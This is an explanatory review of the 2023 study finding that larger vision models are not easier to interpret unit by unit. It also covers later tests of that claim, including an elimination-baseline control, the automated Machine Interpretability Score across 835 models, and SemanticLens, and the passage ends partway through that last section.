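# "Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models": the 2023 study and later tests of its claim

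## What the study asked and how it measured interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. In vision models, which process images, researchers have often started with a single unit and tried to work out which images make it respond. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked whether this gets easier as models grow. They had crowd workers predict the behaviour of units in nine vision models and found that none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a network from almost a decade earlier. They concluded that scale alone does not make models interpretable, so anyone who wants interpretable models will have to design for interpretability.

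"Scale" here means both the number of a model's parameters, which are the values adjusted during training, and the amount of training data. The two can vary independently. The nine models range from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Their training data range from ImageNet, a standard collection of about a million photographs sorted into a thousand categories, to 400 million images from LAION, a collection gathered from the web.

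### Units, and two ways to explain them

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a map of numbers, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern fits. The 2023 study treated each channel as one unit and used the map's average as the unit's activation, as *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) had done. Two of the nine models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches instead of sliding filters over it. In these models, a unit is one neuron of a feedforward layer.

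Each image produces a single activation value for a unit, so one can rank all the images in ImageNet by how strongly they activate it. The images at the two ends of that ranking are the unit's natural exemplars, and looking at them is the simplest way to guess what the unit detects. But visual features rarely occur alone. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its strongest exemplars would probably all show birds, so a viewer couldn't tell from them whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beaks, the claws or the blue sky behind.

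Feature visualization is meant to avoid this problem. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) popularized a version that starts from random noise, computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the unit's activation, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. Since the image is built only from changes that raise the activation, a unit that responds to feathers should produce feathers without the bird. In practice, this procedure alone produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit but means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add constraints that push the image towards natural structure, and these partly determine the result. A single run also tends to show only one facet of what a unit responds to, so researchers usually generate several images together and add a "diversity term" that rewards differences among them.

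### Why scale might have helped

One argument is that training on more data could make a model's units easier for people to recognise, by leading the model to rely on the same image features as people do. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared models with people on 17 sets of unusual images, such as sketches and pictures with altered colours or contrast. They measured error consistency, which is whether two observers fail on the same images more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Models with very large training sets came closer to the human pattern of errors, perhaps because they rely on more of the same features.

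Zimmermann and colleagues call this "conceivable", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. On 12 of the 17 sets, the gap between models and people stayed large, and the more robust models did no better on those sets. Error patterns also describe only a network's outputs, and a network could produce human-like outputs using units that no person could understand.

The other argument concerns the number of parameters and rests on superposition, the encoding of more features than a network has units. Suppose a layer represents each feature *i* as a direction Wᵢ in the space of its units' activations, and its activations are the sum of xᵢWᵢ over all features, where xᵢ is how strongly feature *i* is present. The next layer can recover feature *i* by taking the dot product with Wᵢ. If the directions have length 1, this gives xᵢ plus a remainder, the sum of xⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) over all other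 features *j*. When the layer has at least as many units as features, the directions can all be perpendicular, which makes the remainder zero, and each feature can have its own unit. Neither is possible with more features than units, so the values recovered for some features include contributions from others.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can let features leak into each other's readings when this causes little error. They trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength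 adds about 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour, which is tolerable if the two features seldom occur together.

If the two dimensions are two units, and one corner of the pentagon lies along the first unit's axis, that unit responds fully to one feature and about a third as strongly to two others. A unit that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a real one in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They used feature visualization to check whether the unit was responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. Apparently it was not, because the visualizations showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

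On this view, a small network is a noisy simulation of a larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues hope that a large enough model would dedicate a neuron to each interpretable property that now appears only in polysemantic neurons. If so, adding neurons should make each one easier to interpret. But this follows only if the number of neurons grows faster than the number of features worth representing. A larger model might use its extra neurons for finer distinctions and still have as many features per neuron as before. More training data could even raise that number by giving the model more features to represent.

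Some informal experience also suggested that scale might help. Chris Olah, whose work on GoogLeNet appears above, once drew a curve on which interpretability falls and then recovers as models become stronger. The dip became known as the "valley of confused abstractions". In a comment on the forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he listed some observations that fit this pattern. A network with no hidden layer that classifies handwritten digits is easy to understand, but adding one hidden layer makes it very hard. Larger convolutional networks on simple images are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, seemed noticeably more interpretable than these, and InceptionV1 more interpretable still.

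Olah told readers not to take the curve too seriously. He had made it for a talk in about 2017 as "a vague intuition", and he said the observations were neither rigorous nor systematic. He also had several competing explanations for them: weak models may lack the capacity for the right abstractions, small datasets may cause overfitting, later models may for some reason have less superposition, or the whole pattern may be peculiar to vision. The same post includes doubts from Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, who pointed out that among transformer language models, the smallest are easier to interpret.

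The trend, if real, is also not obviously a trend in scale. The last step on Olah's list is from AlexNet to GoogLeNet, which is a better network but a smaller one. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters, roughly nine times as many as GoogLeNet. In any case, the list ends with GoogLeNet, the first of the nine models in the 2023 study.

### One trial

To quantify how well people understand a unit, Zimmermann and colleagues used a task from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020).

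Each trial concerns one unit. Nine reference images on the right of the screen activate the unit strongly, and nine on the left activate it weakly, meaning at the bottom of its range, where activations are negative. The references are either all natural exemplars or all feature visualizations. Two query images appear in the middle, one above the other. They are always real photographs, one from each end of the unit's range. The question on the screen is "Which image at the center matches the Right References better?" The participant must choose one by clicking 1, 2 or 3 next to it, and the number records their confidence. A coloured frame then shows whether the answer was right.

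Participants don't need to know what a neural network is to do this task. Borowski and colleagues had found no significant difference between people who knew convolutional networks and people who did not. In their laboratory experiments on GoogLeNet, participants chose correctly 92 percent of the time with natural exemplars and 82 percent with feature visualizations. Without references, they scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, which means they were getting their answers from the references and not just picking the more striking of the two photographs.

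The task measures whether people can predict a unit's response to extreme natural images. This is a necessary part of understanding the unit, but it doesn't show that they can name the feature. For the feather unit, the right-hand references are nine birds, the left-hand ones are not birds, and the queries might be a parrot and a truck. A participant who thinks the unit detects beaks will pick the parrot and be marked correct. So will a participant who has no theory and just sees that parrots go with birds. Participants can also answer correctly for a polysemantic unit: if some of the references are cats and some are cars, a query that shows a cat matches well enough. Borowski and colleagues say that they were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and did not know how the participants had done it.

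They had also designed the task to bring out people's best performance, and small changes make it much harder. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (the 2021 team) showed participants two copies of the same photograph, each with a uniformly coloured square covering a different place, and asked which copy activated the unit more. Accuracy was 60 percent without references and only 66 to 68 percent with them. The same team repeated the main laboratory comparison on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and again found natural exemplars more helpful than synthetic images, which partly justified the 2023 study's use of crowd workers.

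The approach also assumes that single units are the right thing to study. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and defend it by noting that participants do better than chance. The measurement cannot capture features that a network spreads across many units, the kind that later tools such as sparse autoencoders try to recover.

### From answers to a score

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would have cost around 25,000 dollars, so the team sampled 84 units from each model. For each one, they picked an eligible layer at random, with equal probability, and then a unit at random within it. Convolutional networks usually have more units in their later layers, so sampling at random from all units would have drawn mostly from those layers. A model's average score is therefore closer to an average over layers than to an average over units.

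The eligible layers differed between models. In most of the convolutional networks, they were the convolution and normalization layers and the outputs of skip-connection blocks, excluding the first convolutions. In GoogLeNet, they were only the last layers of each building block, as in the earlier experiments. The difference is small, but it affects the model used as the baseline for the others.

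For each unit, the team prepared twenty trials and used ten, saving the rest for a later experiment. The 180 images that activated the unit most strongly served as natural references, and the next 20 served as queries. To keep the trials comparable, the team divided the references into nine bands by activation and gave each trial one image from each band. They repeated this procedure with the images that activated the unit most weakly. Three people answered each of the ten trials, so each unit received responses from 30 different people.

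For one model and one type of reference image, 63 accepted participants completed 40 trials each, which gave 2,520 responses, or 30 for each of 84 units.

A unit's interpretability score is the share of its responses that are correct, and guessing would give about 0.5. If 24 of a unit's 30 responses are correct, its score is 0.80. The binomial standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 0.07, which gives a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.66 to 0.94. The interval should be a little wider, because this calculation treats the 30 responses as independent, when three people at a time saw the same images. A model's average over 84 units is much more precise, with a standard error of about 0.016 if the units' scores have a standard deviation of 0.15.

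### How large a difference the study could detect

The 0.15 figure comes from a pilot in which the first authors and other lab members did the task themselves, on units from GoogLeNet and from a ResNet-50 trained against adversarial perturbations (tiny changes to an image that fool a classifier). The two models differed by 0.10 in the share of correct answers, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Zimmermann and colleagues decided that a difference of 10 percentage points between models would be practically relevant. They gave no separate argument for this threshold, which matches the difference in the pilot.

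Dividing 0.10 by 0.15 gives an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.67. The team calculated that a Mann-Whitney U test would need 86 units per model to have a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect of this size at a significance level of 0.01. This test compares ranks and does not assume that scores follow a bell curve, which suits scores that mostly lie between 0.5 and 1. At 30 responses per unit and 40 trials per person, 86 units would have required 64.5 participants, so the team settled on 84 units and 63 participants.

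This calculation matters because the study's main result is the absence of a difference. The experiment would very probably have detected a real difference of 10 points between two models. By a normal approximation, the same test at the same significance level would detect a real difference of 5 points only about one time in three. The plan also allowed for up to five significance tests, but nine models make 36 pairs, and correcting for that many comparisons lowers the chance of detection further. The design is therefore good at ruling out large gains from scale between particular models but rather poor at ruling out modest ones.

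### Keeping the comparison fair

Online workers are sometimes inattentive, and random clicking would pull every model's score towards 0.5 and hide real differences. The team therefore admitted only workers with at least 2,000 approved jobs and an approval rate of 99 percent. Participants had to pass practice trials and then answer at least four of five obvious "catch" trials correctly. The team also excluded anyone who finished in under 135 seconds, took more than 2,500 seconds, or chose the same screen position in over 90 percent of trials. Of 133,310 trials, 76,000 remained. The excluded responses included 10,570 that were removed only because a technical fault had let workers take part more than once. The team published both accepted and rejected responses as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which records the choice, confidence rating and reaction time for each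 response.

Feature visualization was also hard to compare fairly across models. Researchers had tuned its settings for GoogLeNet over the years, and the team found that those settings do not carry over to other models. In extreme cases, the best settings differed between two units in the same layer. Using fixed settings would have put some models at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to their units.

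They therefore tuned the procedure for each unit separately. The optimization ran for at least 2,500 steps and stopped once the gradients were no longer shrinking. They set the weight on the diversity term to the largest value they could find at which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. They started at 1, multiplied the weight by ten until the images activated the unit too weakly, and then narrowed down the value in six halving steps. This makes the models comparable in how strongly the images activate their units, but it cannot guarantee that the images are equally easy for people to make sense of.

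The team found no acceptable way to generate synthetic images for the two vision transformers. The one published method produced intelligible images only with a step that adds large-scale noise, which in their view amounts to searching for activating images at random. They therefore tested the transformers only with natural exemplars, so the comparison with synthetic images covers seven models.

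## Results for the nine models

Zimmermann and colleagues chose nine models that vary in four respects, and several models serve in more than one comparison.

| What varies | Models compared |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | From GoogLeNet (6.8 million) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Architecture | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 (width and depth); ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B (transformer or convolutional blocks) |
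| Training data | ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50; ViT-B and CLIP ViT-B |
| Adversarial robustness | ResNet-50 and robust ResNet-50 |

WideResNet-50 is a ResNet-50 with more channels, and DenseNet-201 is a much deeper network. ViT-B is a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-B is a recent convolutional network. Each pair in the training-data comparison has one model trained on ImageNet and a CLIP version trained on LAION images and their captions. CLIP trains a model to match images with their captions instead of sorting images into categories.

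### Scores

With natural exemplars, participants picked the right query image in about 80 percent of trials, whichever model the units came from. Feature visualizations helped less than natural exemplars for all seven models tested with them, as Borowski and colleagues had found for GoogLeNet. No model scored higher than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, scored lower.

Most pairs of models did not differ significantly with either kind of reference image. The team compared the pairs using the rank-based Conover test with the Holm correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of comparisons grows.

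Better classifiers were no easier to interpret. Their ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60 to 85 percent, but interpretability scores with natural exemplars did not depend on accuracy, and scores with feature visualizations fell as accuracy rose. The results were similar when the team ordered the models by how closely their decisions matched people's, using the benchmark of Geirhos and colleagues. This is evidence against the first argument for expecting scale to help, which took human-like decisions as a sign of human-like features inside the network. However, nine models (seven for feature visualizations) are few for identifying a trend, and the paper gives no correlation coefficients for these comparisons.

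For every model, participants were more confident with natural exemplars than with feature visualizations. Their confident answers with natural exemplars were right more often than their hesitant ones for almost all models, but with feature visualizations, this was true for at most two models. People therefore generally couldn't tell when a synthetic image had helped them.

With feature visualizations, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, and higher than every other model except GoogLeNet. Adversarially trained networks have fewer of the meaningless pixel patterns that can raise a unit's activation, so their synthetic images should be cleaner. Natural exemplars were still far more helpful, and with those the model scored about the same as the rest. Adversarial training therefore seems to have improved the synthetic images more than the interpretability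 of the units.

People often understood a unit from photographs but not from synthetic images. Within a model, the rank correlation between units' scores under the two methods ranged from 0.11 (ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50) to 0.46 (WideResNet-50). Part of the mismatch is noise, because each score rests on only about 30 responses. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, estimated that this noise would limit even a perfect predictor to a correlation of about 0.82 with the human scores. Most of the correlations between the two methods are too low for noise to be the whole explanation, so a unit's score also depends on the method used to explain it.

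### Which units are easier to understand

Units within the same model differ considerably in interpretability, even though the model averages are close. Depth may explain some of this variation, so the team correlated each layer's average score with the layer's position in the network. Seven models showed no significant correlation, with values between −0.16 and 0.28. The two CLIP models showed significant correlations of 0.39 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.64 for CLIP ViT-B, compared with 0.16 and 0.26 for the same architectures trained on ImageNet.

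Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that training on large datasets might make later layers easier to interpret and early layers harder. If so, training data affects interpretability, but averaging over the layers cancels the effect out. The evidence is only suggestive, because a significant correlation in one model and a non-significant one in its counterpart do not show that the two models differ, and the paper reports no test of the difference.

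The team released its data partly so that others could work out what makes some units easier to interpret than others. The dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability*, covers 767 units and includes participants' responses and the query images and explanations they saw. The experiment cost around 12,000 dollars, and the team hoped the responses would help researchers build an automated measure that needs no participants. The dataset includes scores but doesn't list unit properties that might predict them. The team tried two such properties itself.

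The first was local contrast, since a unit that responds at one clear spot in an image might be easier to understand than one that responds all over it. In the seven convolutional models, the correlations between local contrast and the interpretability score ranged from −0.24 to 0.14. The strongest was negative, although a positive correlation was expected.

The second was sparseness. A unit that stays inactive for most images may respond to something specific, which people might find easier to recognise. The team measured sparseness both as the share of a unit's activation map that is zero or negative, averaged over ImageNet's validation images, and as the share of images for which the entire map is zero or negative. It reported no meaningful relation between sparseness and interpretability.

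Two measures and nine models give 18 correlations between a unit's sparsity and how well people understand it. By chance alone, about one would have a p-value below 0.05. Five do, and all five are positive. The largest is 0.40, for CLIP ResNet-50. Sparser units may therefore be somewhat easier to understand in some models, but the relation is too weak to predict how well people will understand any particular unit.

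### Harder trials

The 80 percent scores come from the easiest trials the team could construct, with query images from the two ends of each unit's activation range. The team also ran harder versions for ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50. The reference images still came from the extremes, but the strongly activating query came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weakly activating one was correspondingly less extreme.

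Scores with natural exemplars fell sharply at the first harder level, the 99th percentile, and kept falling at the levels after that. The team tried feature visualizations at only one harder level, and only on ResNet-50, where scores dropped close to chance. Almost every unit became harder to predict. The size of a unit's drop depended little on its original score, so the easy task does not identify the units that people would understand more generally.

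The paper describes the first step, from easy queries to those at the 99th percentile, as only slightly more difficult. This small change in percentile is a large change in rank. About 12,800 of ImageNet's 1.28 million images activate a unit more strongly than an image at the 99th percentile, compared with fewer than 200 for an easy query. Someone who has seen nine of the top 180 images therefore has to generalize to images ranked thousands of places lower.

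Zimmermann and colleagues consider whether this makes the test unfair. It would be unfair if a unit's activations formed separate clusters, with one kind of image in a small peak at the top and another kind lower down, because references from the top would not help with queries from below. The team plotted the activations and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, so it expects the harder queries to involve the same behaviour as the easy ones.

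Two points weaken this defence. The plots show 15 units from GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two models in the harder trials. A single peak also does not imply a single feature. A polysemantic unit might respond most strongly to cats and slightly less strongly to cars, and the two distributions could overlap enough to form one peak.

But the harder trials are informative even without this defence. The next layer of a network receives a unit's moderate activations as well as its extreme ones, so someone who can predict only the extremes understands only part of what the unit does. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, similarly criticise studies that check verbal explanations only against the most strongly activating inputs, because an explanation can fit those and still be wrong about weaker activations. If a unit responds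 to different things at different strengths, participants' failure in the harder trials correctly reflects how little the top images reveal about it.

The paper also discloses a sampling mistake. The harder experiment used 80 units, but only 63 of them were the same at every level of difficulty. The team repeated the comparison on those 63 and found the same rapid decline.

None of this adds much evidence about scale. The harder trials compare only one pair of models, and scores fell steeply for both.

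### What the comparison can establish

In the abstract, Zimmermann and colleagues go further than their statistics, writing that the latest models appear less interpretable than older ones, "hinting at a regression". They make a stronger claim on the project's web page, calling GoogLeNet "still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art vision models". That is hard to reconcile with their statement on the same page that none of the design choices had "any significant effect". If all nine models were equally interpretable, GoogLeNet would still come first by chance in one experiment out of nine. Its units also came from a narrower selection of layers than those of the other convolutional networks, which may have helped or hurt its result.

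The results also do not rule out small differences between models. The standard error of a model's average, estimated earlier, is about 0.016, so the difference between two models has a 95 percent margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The true scores of two models that both measure 80 percent could therefore differ by four points. The paper's wording, "no practically relevant differences", is more careful than a claim of no difference and fits the 10-point threshold that the team had set. The 2024 follow-up from the same lab describes the earlier comparison as "a noisy average over a few units for a few models".

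Careless answers could make real gaps look even smaller. Oikarinen and colleagues found that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave the wrong label about 13 percent of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If participants in the 2023 study had made mistakes at that rate, a true gap of 10 points would have appeared as about 7. The study's strict filters probably kept the rate lower. But the 10-point gap used to plan the study came from a pilot with lab members, who presumably made fewer mistakes than crowd workers.

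Also, no comparison changes only the factor being tested. GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B differ in size, but also in almost every other aspect of their design. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 come closest to a clean test of size. The pair is also a good test of the superposition argument, because WideResNet-50 has more units per layer to represent its features. Both models scored about 80 percent with natural exemplars. This is some evidence that adding units does not help much, but it comes from a single pair.

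The comparison of training data has the same weakness. The CLIP models saw hundreds of times as many images as their counterparts, but they also learned a different task, matching images to captions. If more data made units easier to understand and this task made them harder, the two effects could cancel. The reference images, which all come from ImageNet, could also put the CLIP models at a disadvantage. LAION contains many kinds of pictures that ImageNet lacks, so the best illustrations of some CLIP units may not have been available.

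The models also span a narrow range of sizes. ConvNeXt-B has 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet. The largest vision model published by then had 22 billion parameters, roughly 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B.

Zimmermann and colleagues write that they could not test the 22-billion-parameter model because its developers had not released its weights, and that experiments with people are too expensive to cover every model. Based on the trends they saw, they thought more models were unlikely to change the overall result drastically. This is a reasonable guess, but a flat trend over a 13-fold range of model sizes is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

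They also concede that a different task might give different results, but reply that theirs closely resembles how researchers interpret units in practice. They accept that the models might already be interpretable and that only the right method of explanation might be missing. They answer that they tested the two best and most widely used methods and saw no gain from scale with either. This answer works if the claim is about what researchers could do with the tools of 2023, but it cannot show that larger models would be no easier to understand with better tools.

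### A control with uninformative images

A later experiment raises doubts about the scores. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out that participants can solve a trial by elimination. In one of their examples, the images that weakly activate the unit show corn. A participant who sees corn in one of the two query images can choose the other without knowing what the unit detects.

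To measure how much this matters, they replaced the nine strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000. These images should reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit, so participants who relied only on them would score 50 percent. On ResNet-50, 62 participants scored 60.0 percent over 2,480 trials (95 percent confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0). On ViT-B/32, the transformer used in the 2023 study, 46 participants scored 53.6 percent over 1,840 trials (51.3 to 55.9).

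Both results are above chance, and sampling error would not easily explain the difference between them. The same raw score can therefore reflect different amounts of understanding in different models. The 2023 study reported no such control, although Zimmermann and colleagues had included a condition without reference images in their earlier occlusion experiments.

Elimination isn't what people usually mean by understanding a unit, though it could be considered a legitimate form of understanding. The task shows the weakly activating images on purpose, and someone who knows that corn lowers a unit's activation knows something true about the unit. But this doesn't justify comparing models in which elimination works to different degrees.

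Colin and colleagues argue that correcting for the baselines reverses the ranking. The 2023 scores were 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for ViT-B/32, but subtracting the baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32.

The reversal depends on the choice of subtraction. A model with a baseline of 60 percent can rise at most 40 points above it, while one with a baseline of 53.6 percent can rise 46.4, so subtraction favours the model with the lower baseline. An alternative is to ask how much of the available room each model used:

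- ResNet-50: (0.83 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.575
- ViT-B/32: (0.80 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) = 0.569

This correction makes them nearly equal. It assumes that participants solve some trials by elimination or luck, and measures how many of the remaining trials the strongly activating images help them solve. That seems the better assumption for a task with a maximum score, but no direct evidence supports either correction. Both leads are also within the margin of error. ResNet-50's original lead of 3 points has a margin of about 4.5, and the reversed lead of about 3 points has a wider margin because the baselines add their own error.

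The control therefore casts doubt on the ranking of these two models without establishing a new one. It most weakens the suggestion of a regression, since ViT was one of the two recent designs behind it and its deficit against ResNet-50 disappears under either correction. The finding that scale brings no large gain is less affected. ViT-B/32 is the larger model and has the lower baseline, so if baselines generally fall with size, the raw scores understate what larger models gain. But Colin and colleagues tested only two of the nine models, and neither was GoogLeNet or ConvNeXt-B. Subtracting baselines would give ConvNeXt-B a 10-point advantage over GoogLeNet only if its baseline were more than 10 points lower, and the only measured difference between baselines is 6.4 points.

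## Whether the result holds across hundreds of models

Experiments with people are too expensive to run on more than a few models. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participants with software. They scored 835 models in about 1,000 GPU hours and estimated that the same comparison with people would have cost more than a billion dollars.

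### The Machine Interpretability Score

The trials are the same as in the human experiment. An image-similarity model called DreamSim, whose developers tuned it to match people's judgements of which images look alike, compares each query with each reference. The similarities are cosines, so they lie between −1 and 1. Averaging them over each set of nine references gives four numbers, for example:

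| | Similarity to strongly activating references | Similarity to weakly activating references |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating query | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Weakly activating query | 0.25 | 0.35 |

For each query, the software subtracts the right-hand number from the left-hand one, which gives 0.20 and −0.10 here. The gap between the two differences, 0.30, measures how easy the choice is. The software rescales the gap and converts it to the probability of a correct choice with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A gap of zero gives 0.5, the same as guessing. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is this probability averaged over 20 trials.

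The paper's formula multiplies the gap by 0.16, which cannot be right. The gap between cosine similarities is at most 4, so no unit could score above 0.65, yet the paper reports scores of 0.99. The constant is presumably a divisor, in which case the example gives 1/(1 + e^(−0.30/0.16)), or about 0.87. The team chose the constant to match the range of the human scores, using 5 percent of the units that people had judged. They fitted nothing else, so overfitting to the human results is unlikely.

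### How well the score predicts people's answers

The team first compared the MIS with the human scores from 2023 and found a correlation of 0.98 across models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comparison has 14 data points for nine models. Two models appear several times, apparently because the team included the harder trials, in which people did much worse. A measure could correlate highly with the human scores by detecting that drop, even if it couldn't rank models with similar scores. The team also tried two older similarity models, LPIPS and DISTS, which did about as well as DreamSim across models, even though their correlations across individual units were only 0.50 and 0.70, respectively.

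With DreamSim, the correlation across units was 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that the noise in the human scores allows.

The most convincing test used units that people had not yet judged. From GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, the team picked the 42 such units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in each model. The high-scoring units had an average MIS of 0.99 in both models, and the low-scoring units averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. The team then ran the usual experiment with 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.85, though selecting units from the two extremes makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Both networks are convolutional, so the experiment provides no new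 evidence that the score works equally well for transformers.

### The ranking of 835 models

Almost all the models came from timm, a widely used library of vision models, and all had at least a final round of training on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units, leaving out each model's first and last layers and any units whose activation never changed.

The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet came first again, so its first place in 2023 was not just a result of its narrower selection of layers. But it scored 0.908, only slightly more than the 0.904 of a version of ResNet-34.

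Models differ mostly in their worst units. The best units score about 0.95 in nearly every model, but some models also have a second cluster of units just above 0.5, which are close to unpredictable. A low average can therefore reflect a minority of uninterpretable units among many ordinary ones, rather than every unit being slightly harder to interpret.

More accurate models tended to score lower. The paper gives the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average MIS as −0.54 in a figure and −0.5 in the text (the rank correlations are −0.59 and −0.55). Even the stronger correlation leaves about 70 percent of the variation in scores unexplained. Some accurate models score well, so high accuracy evidently doesn't require units that are much harder to interpret. A version of ResNet-50 has an MIS of 0.901 and classifies 81 percent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 69 percent for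 GoogLeNet. A small transformer from the EVA-02 family has an MIS of 0.890 and reaches 86 percent accuracy.

### Accuracy is not scale

The 2024 paper does not report how the MIS relates to a model's number of parameters or amount of training data. It compares the MIS with accuracy, input resolution (which made no difference) and properties of individual layers. The result for accuracy is not necessarily a result for scale, because accuracy also depends on architecture and training method. Larger models trained on more data are usually more accurate, but timm contains many small, efficient models as well as large, old and fairly inaccurate ones such as VGG-19.

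The correlation of −0.54 between accuracy and MIS is weak evidence about how MIS varies with size. It guarantees a negative correlation between size and MIS only if size and accuracy have a correlation above √(1 − 0.54²), or about 0.84, which would be very high for such a mixed collection of models. If size and accuracy had a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between size and MIS could be anything from almost −1 to about 0.46. A small network from 2014 ranked first out of 835, so interpretability is unlikely to rise steeply and reliably with size. But the ranking doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from size or show that size does harm.

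The MIS also has the same weakness as the task it imitates, which people can partly solve by elimination. The gap in the formula is the sum of two parts. The first is how much better the strongly activating query matches the strongly activating references than the other query does (0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 in the example). The second, which corresponds to elimination, is how much better the other query matches the weakly activating references than the strongly activating query does (0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10). If the strongly activating references were useless, the first part would be zero, but the trial would still score 0.65.

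This would matter less if elimination worked equally well for every model, but the 2024 paper does not test whether it does. The 835 models' averages span only about 11 points, so even modest differences in how much elimination helps could change the models' order.

### Wider and deeper layers

Under the superposition argument, wider layers should be easier to interpret. The 2024 team tested this by sorting layers into five groups according to their width relative to other layers in the same network. They found a correlation of 0.94 between width and average MIS for convolutional and linear layers. They took this as a hint that widening a model's layers, rather than adding more layers, could make it more interpretable.

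The correlation between layer width and interpretability is only a hint that width helps. Averaging within five groups removes most of the variation between layers, and on the ungrouped data the correlation falls to 0.26. For batch normalization layers, which rescale the output of other layers, it falls to 0.06. Width is also tied to depth, because convolutional networks usually get wider towards the end. The paper mentions this problem but does not correct for it. Comparing layers within a network also gives little evidence about what would happen if someone widened the whole network. The 2023 study compared ResNet-50 with the wider WideResNet-50 and found no clear benefit.

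The average MIS is high in the first layers, falls over the first fifth of the network, then rises steadily until it drops again in the last tenth. The 2023 study found no significant correlation between interpretability and layer depth in most of its models, but it tested for a consistent rise or fall, which is a poor way to detect a curve of this shape.

### What happens during training

Zimmermann and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (complete passes through the training images) and calculated the MIS after each one. The score was above chance before training because many units of the untrained network respond to colour. It jumped to about 0.93 after the first epoch, with most of the increase coming from the later layers, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy rose.

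The team hypothesises that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, since these are the quickest way to improve. A blue image, for instance, is somewhat more likely to show a fish. People can easily recognise such detectors, but the team thinks training then replaces them with more complex ones. As support, the team shows images for a few units. Each unit's images share an obvious feature after the first epoch but not after the last. These examples fit the hypothesis, but the team chose them from the units whose scores fell most, in a single training run.

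At its peak, after one epoch, this ResNet-50 had a higher average MIS than any of the 835 fully trained models, including GoogLeNet, even though it was still a poor classifier. A network can evidently get a very high MIS by detecting very little. This could also explain some of GoogLeNet's lead if its features are simpler than those of newer models, but the paper does not measure how complex the features are.

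The experiment changed only the number of passes over the training images. The number of parameters and the images stayed the same, so it also doesn't test scale.

### A measure that favours larger networks

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues used a different automated measure and reached partly opposite conclusions in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2025. SemanticLens comes from Fraunhofer HHI, a research institute in Berlin.

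SemanticLens collects the images that activate a unit most and crops each one to the region that matters for the unit. A general-purpose pretrained model, such as CLIP, then converts each crop into a vector. The unit's "clarity" is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of these vectors. To measure "polysemanticity", the software sorts the vectors into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each, and subtracts the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. A unit that responds to both cats and cars should get a high value, because the two sums point in different directions. In studies with more than 218 participants, the measures correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74.

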